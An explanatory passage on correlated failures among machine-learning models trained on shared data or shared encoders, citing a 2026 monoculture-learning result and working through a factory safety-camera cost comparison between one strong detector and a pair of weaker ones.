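Firms that want different models may have only the same public images to train on. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether k models trained on one dataset can fail together as rarely as k models trained on separate datasets. They consider yes-or-no classification, require each model to be accurate on its own, and measure the chance that all k models get a particular input wrong.

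Their main negative result is that for some tasks and inputs, no training method can make this chance small without more data. To reduce it to γ, the trainer must multiply the ordinary amount of data by a factor that grows in proportion to log(1/γ). For example, if one picture in 1,000 shows a certain kind of face, a sample of 1,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. When the group is missing, none of the models has examples of it to learn from, so training ten models instead of one may not help. This is a worst case, and other tasks may need less data. The result is consistent with the conjecture that the CelebA models trained from scratch failed together because they shared a narrow set of training pictures.

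More training runs do help when a failure depends on random choices during training, such as the starting values. Let q be the chance that one run gets the input wrong. Let ρ be an upper limit on how often two runs with the same random choices, but different samples of data, disagree about that input. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that k runs on the same data all fail is at most

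(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, this limit is 4% for two runs and 0.8% for three, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. However, making training this stable can take a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that dividing the data and training each model on its own part is usually more efficient, unless the trainer needs the stability for another reason. Each part still has to be large enough to train an accurate model.

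A shared encoder adds another source of joint failure. Suppose one in ten encoders produced by some training method cannot register a certain kind of crack, and the other nine always can. If two inspection systems are built on the same encoder, there is a 10% chance that both miss the crack. If each has its own independently trained encoder, the chance is 1%. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally cannot fix a blind spot that comes from the encoder.

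### Choosing between one detector and two

Consider a factory that wants a camera to stop a machine when a person comes near. It can buy one strong detector, which misses 2% of people, or the weaker detectors A and B, which miss 5% each. All three raise false alarms on 1% of empty pictures. With A and B, the machine stops if either detects a person. The pair misses as many people as the strong detector when

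0.05² + r × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02

which gives r = 0.37. Below that correlation, the pair misses fewer people.

Costs lower the threshold. Suppose that in a year the camera takes 10,000 pictures with a person and 100,000 without. A miss costs $200 on average and a false alarm $5. Maintaining and testing one detector costs $6,000 a year, and testing A and B together costs another $3,000. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that r is the same for misses and false alarms:

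| Yearly cost | Strong detector | Pair, r = 0.1 | Pair, r = 0.3 | Pair, r = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | $40,000 | $14,500 | $33,500 | $55,350 |
| False alarms | $5,000 | $9,460 | $8,470 | $7,330 |
| Maintenance and testing | $6,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $51,000 | $38,960 | $56,970 | $77,680 |

The pair is now the better choice only if r is below 0.23. If the pair cost no more to maintain and test than the strong detector, that threshold would be 0.33. The last column uses Bugaud's correlation between families, and at that value the pair is clearly the worse choice. The factory could also keep the strong detector and add A as a second check. With the same upkeep as the pair, this beats the strong detector alone if the correlation between the strong detector and A is below 0.43.

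Even if r is low on ordinary pictures, the second detector may not help against someone who is trying to evade the camera. If a patterned jacket hides its wearer from both A and B, the second detector adds nothing. To check for this, the factory would have to test the pair with patterns computed to fool both detectors, which would add to the $3,000.

Measuring r also takes many pictures, because joint misses are rare. At r = 0.23, a test with 1,000 pictures of people would produce about 14 joint misses, give or take 4 by chance. That variation could shift the estimate of r by about 0.08 in either direction, so the factory could easily make the wrong choice. With 10,000 pictures, the uncertainty falls to about 0.02. The factory would need to repeat the test whenever either supplier updates its model, because an update can change which people a detector misses without changing how many.
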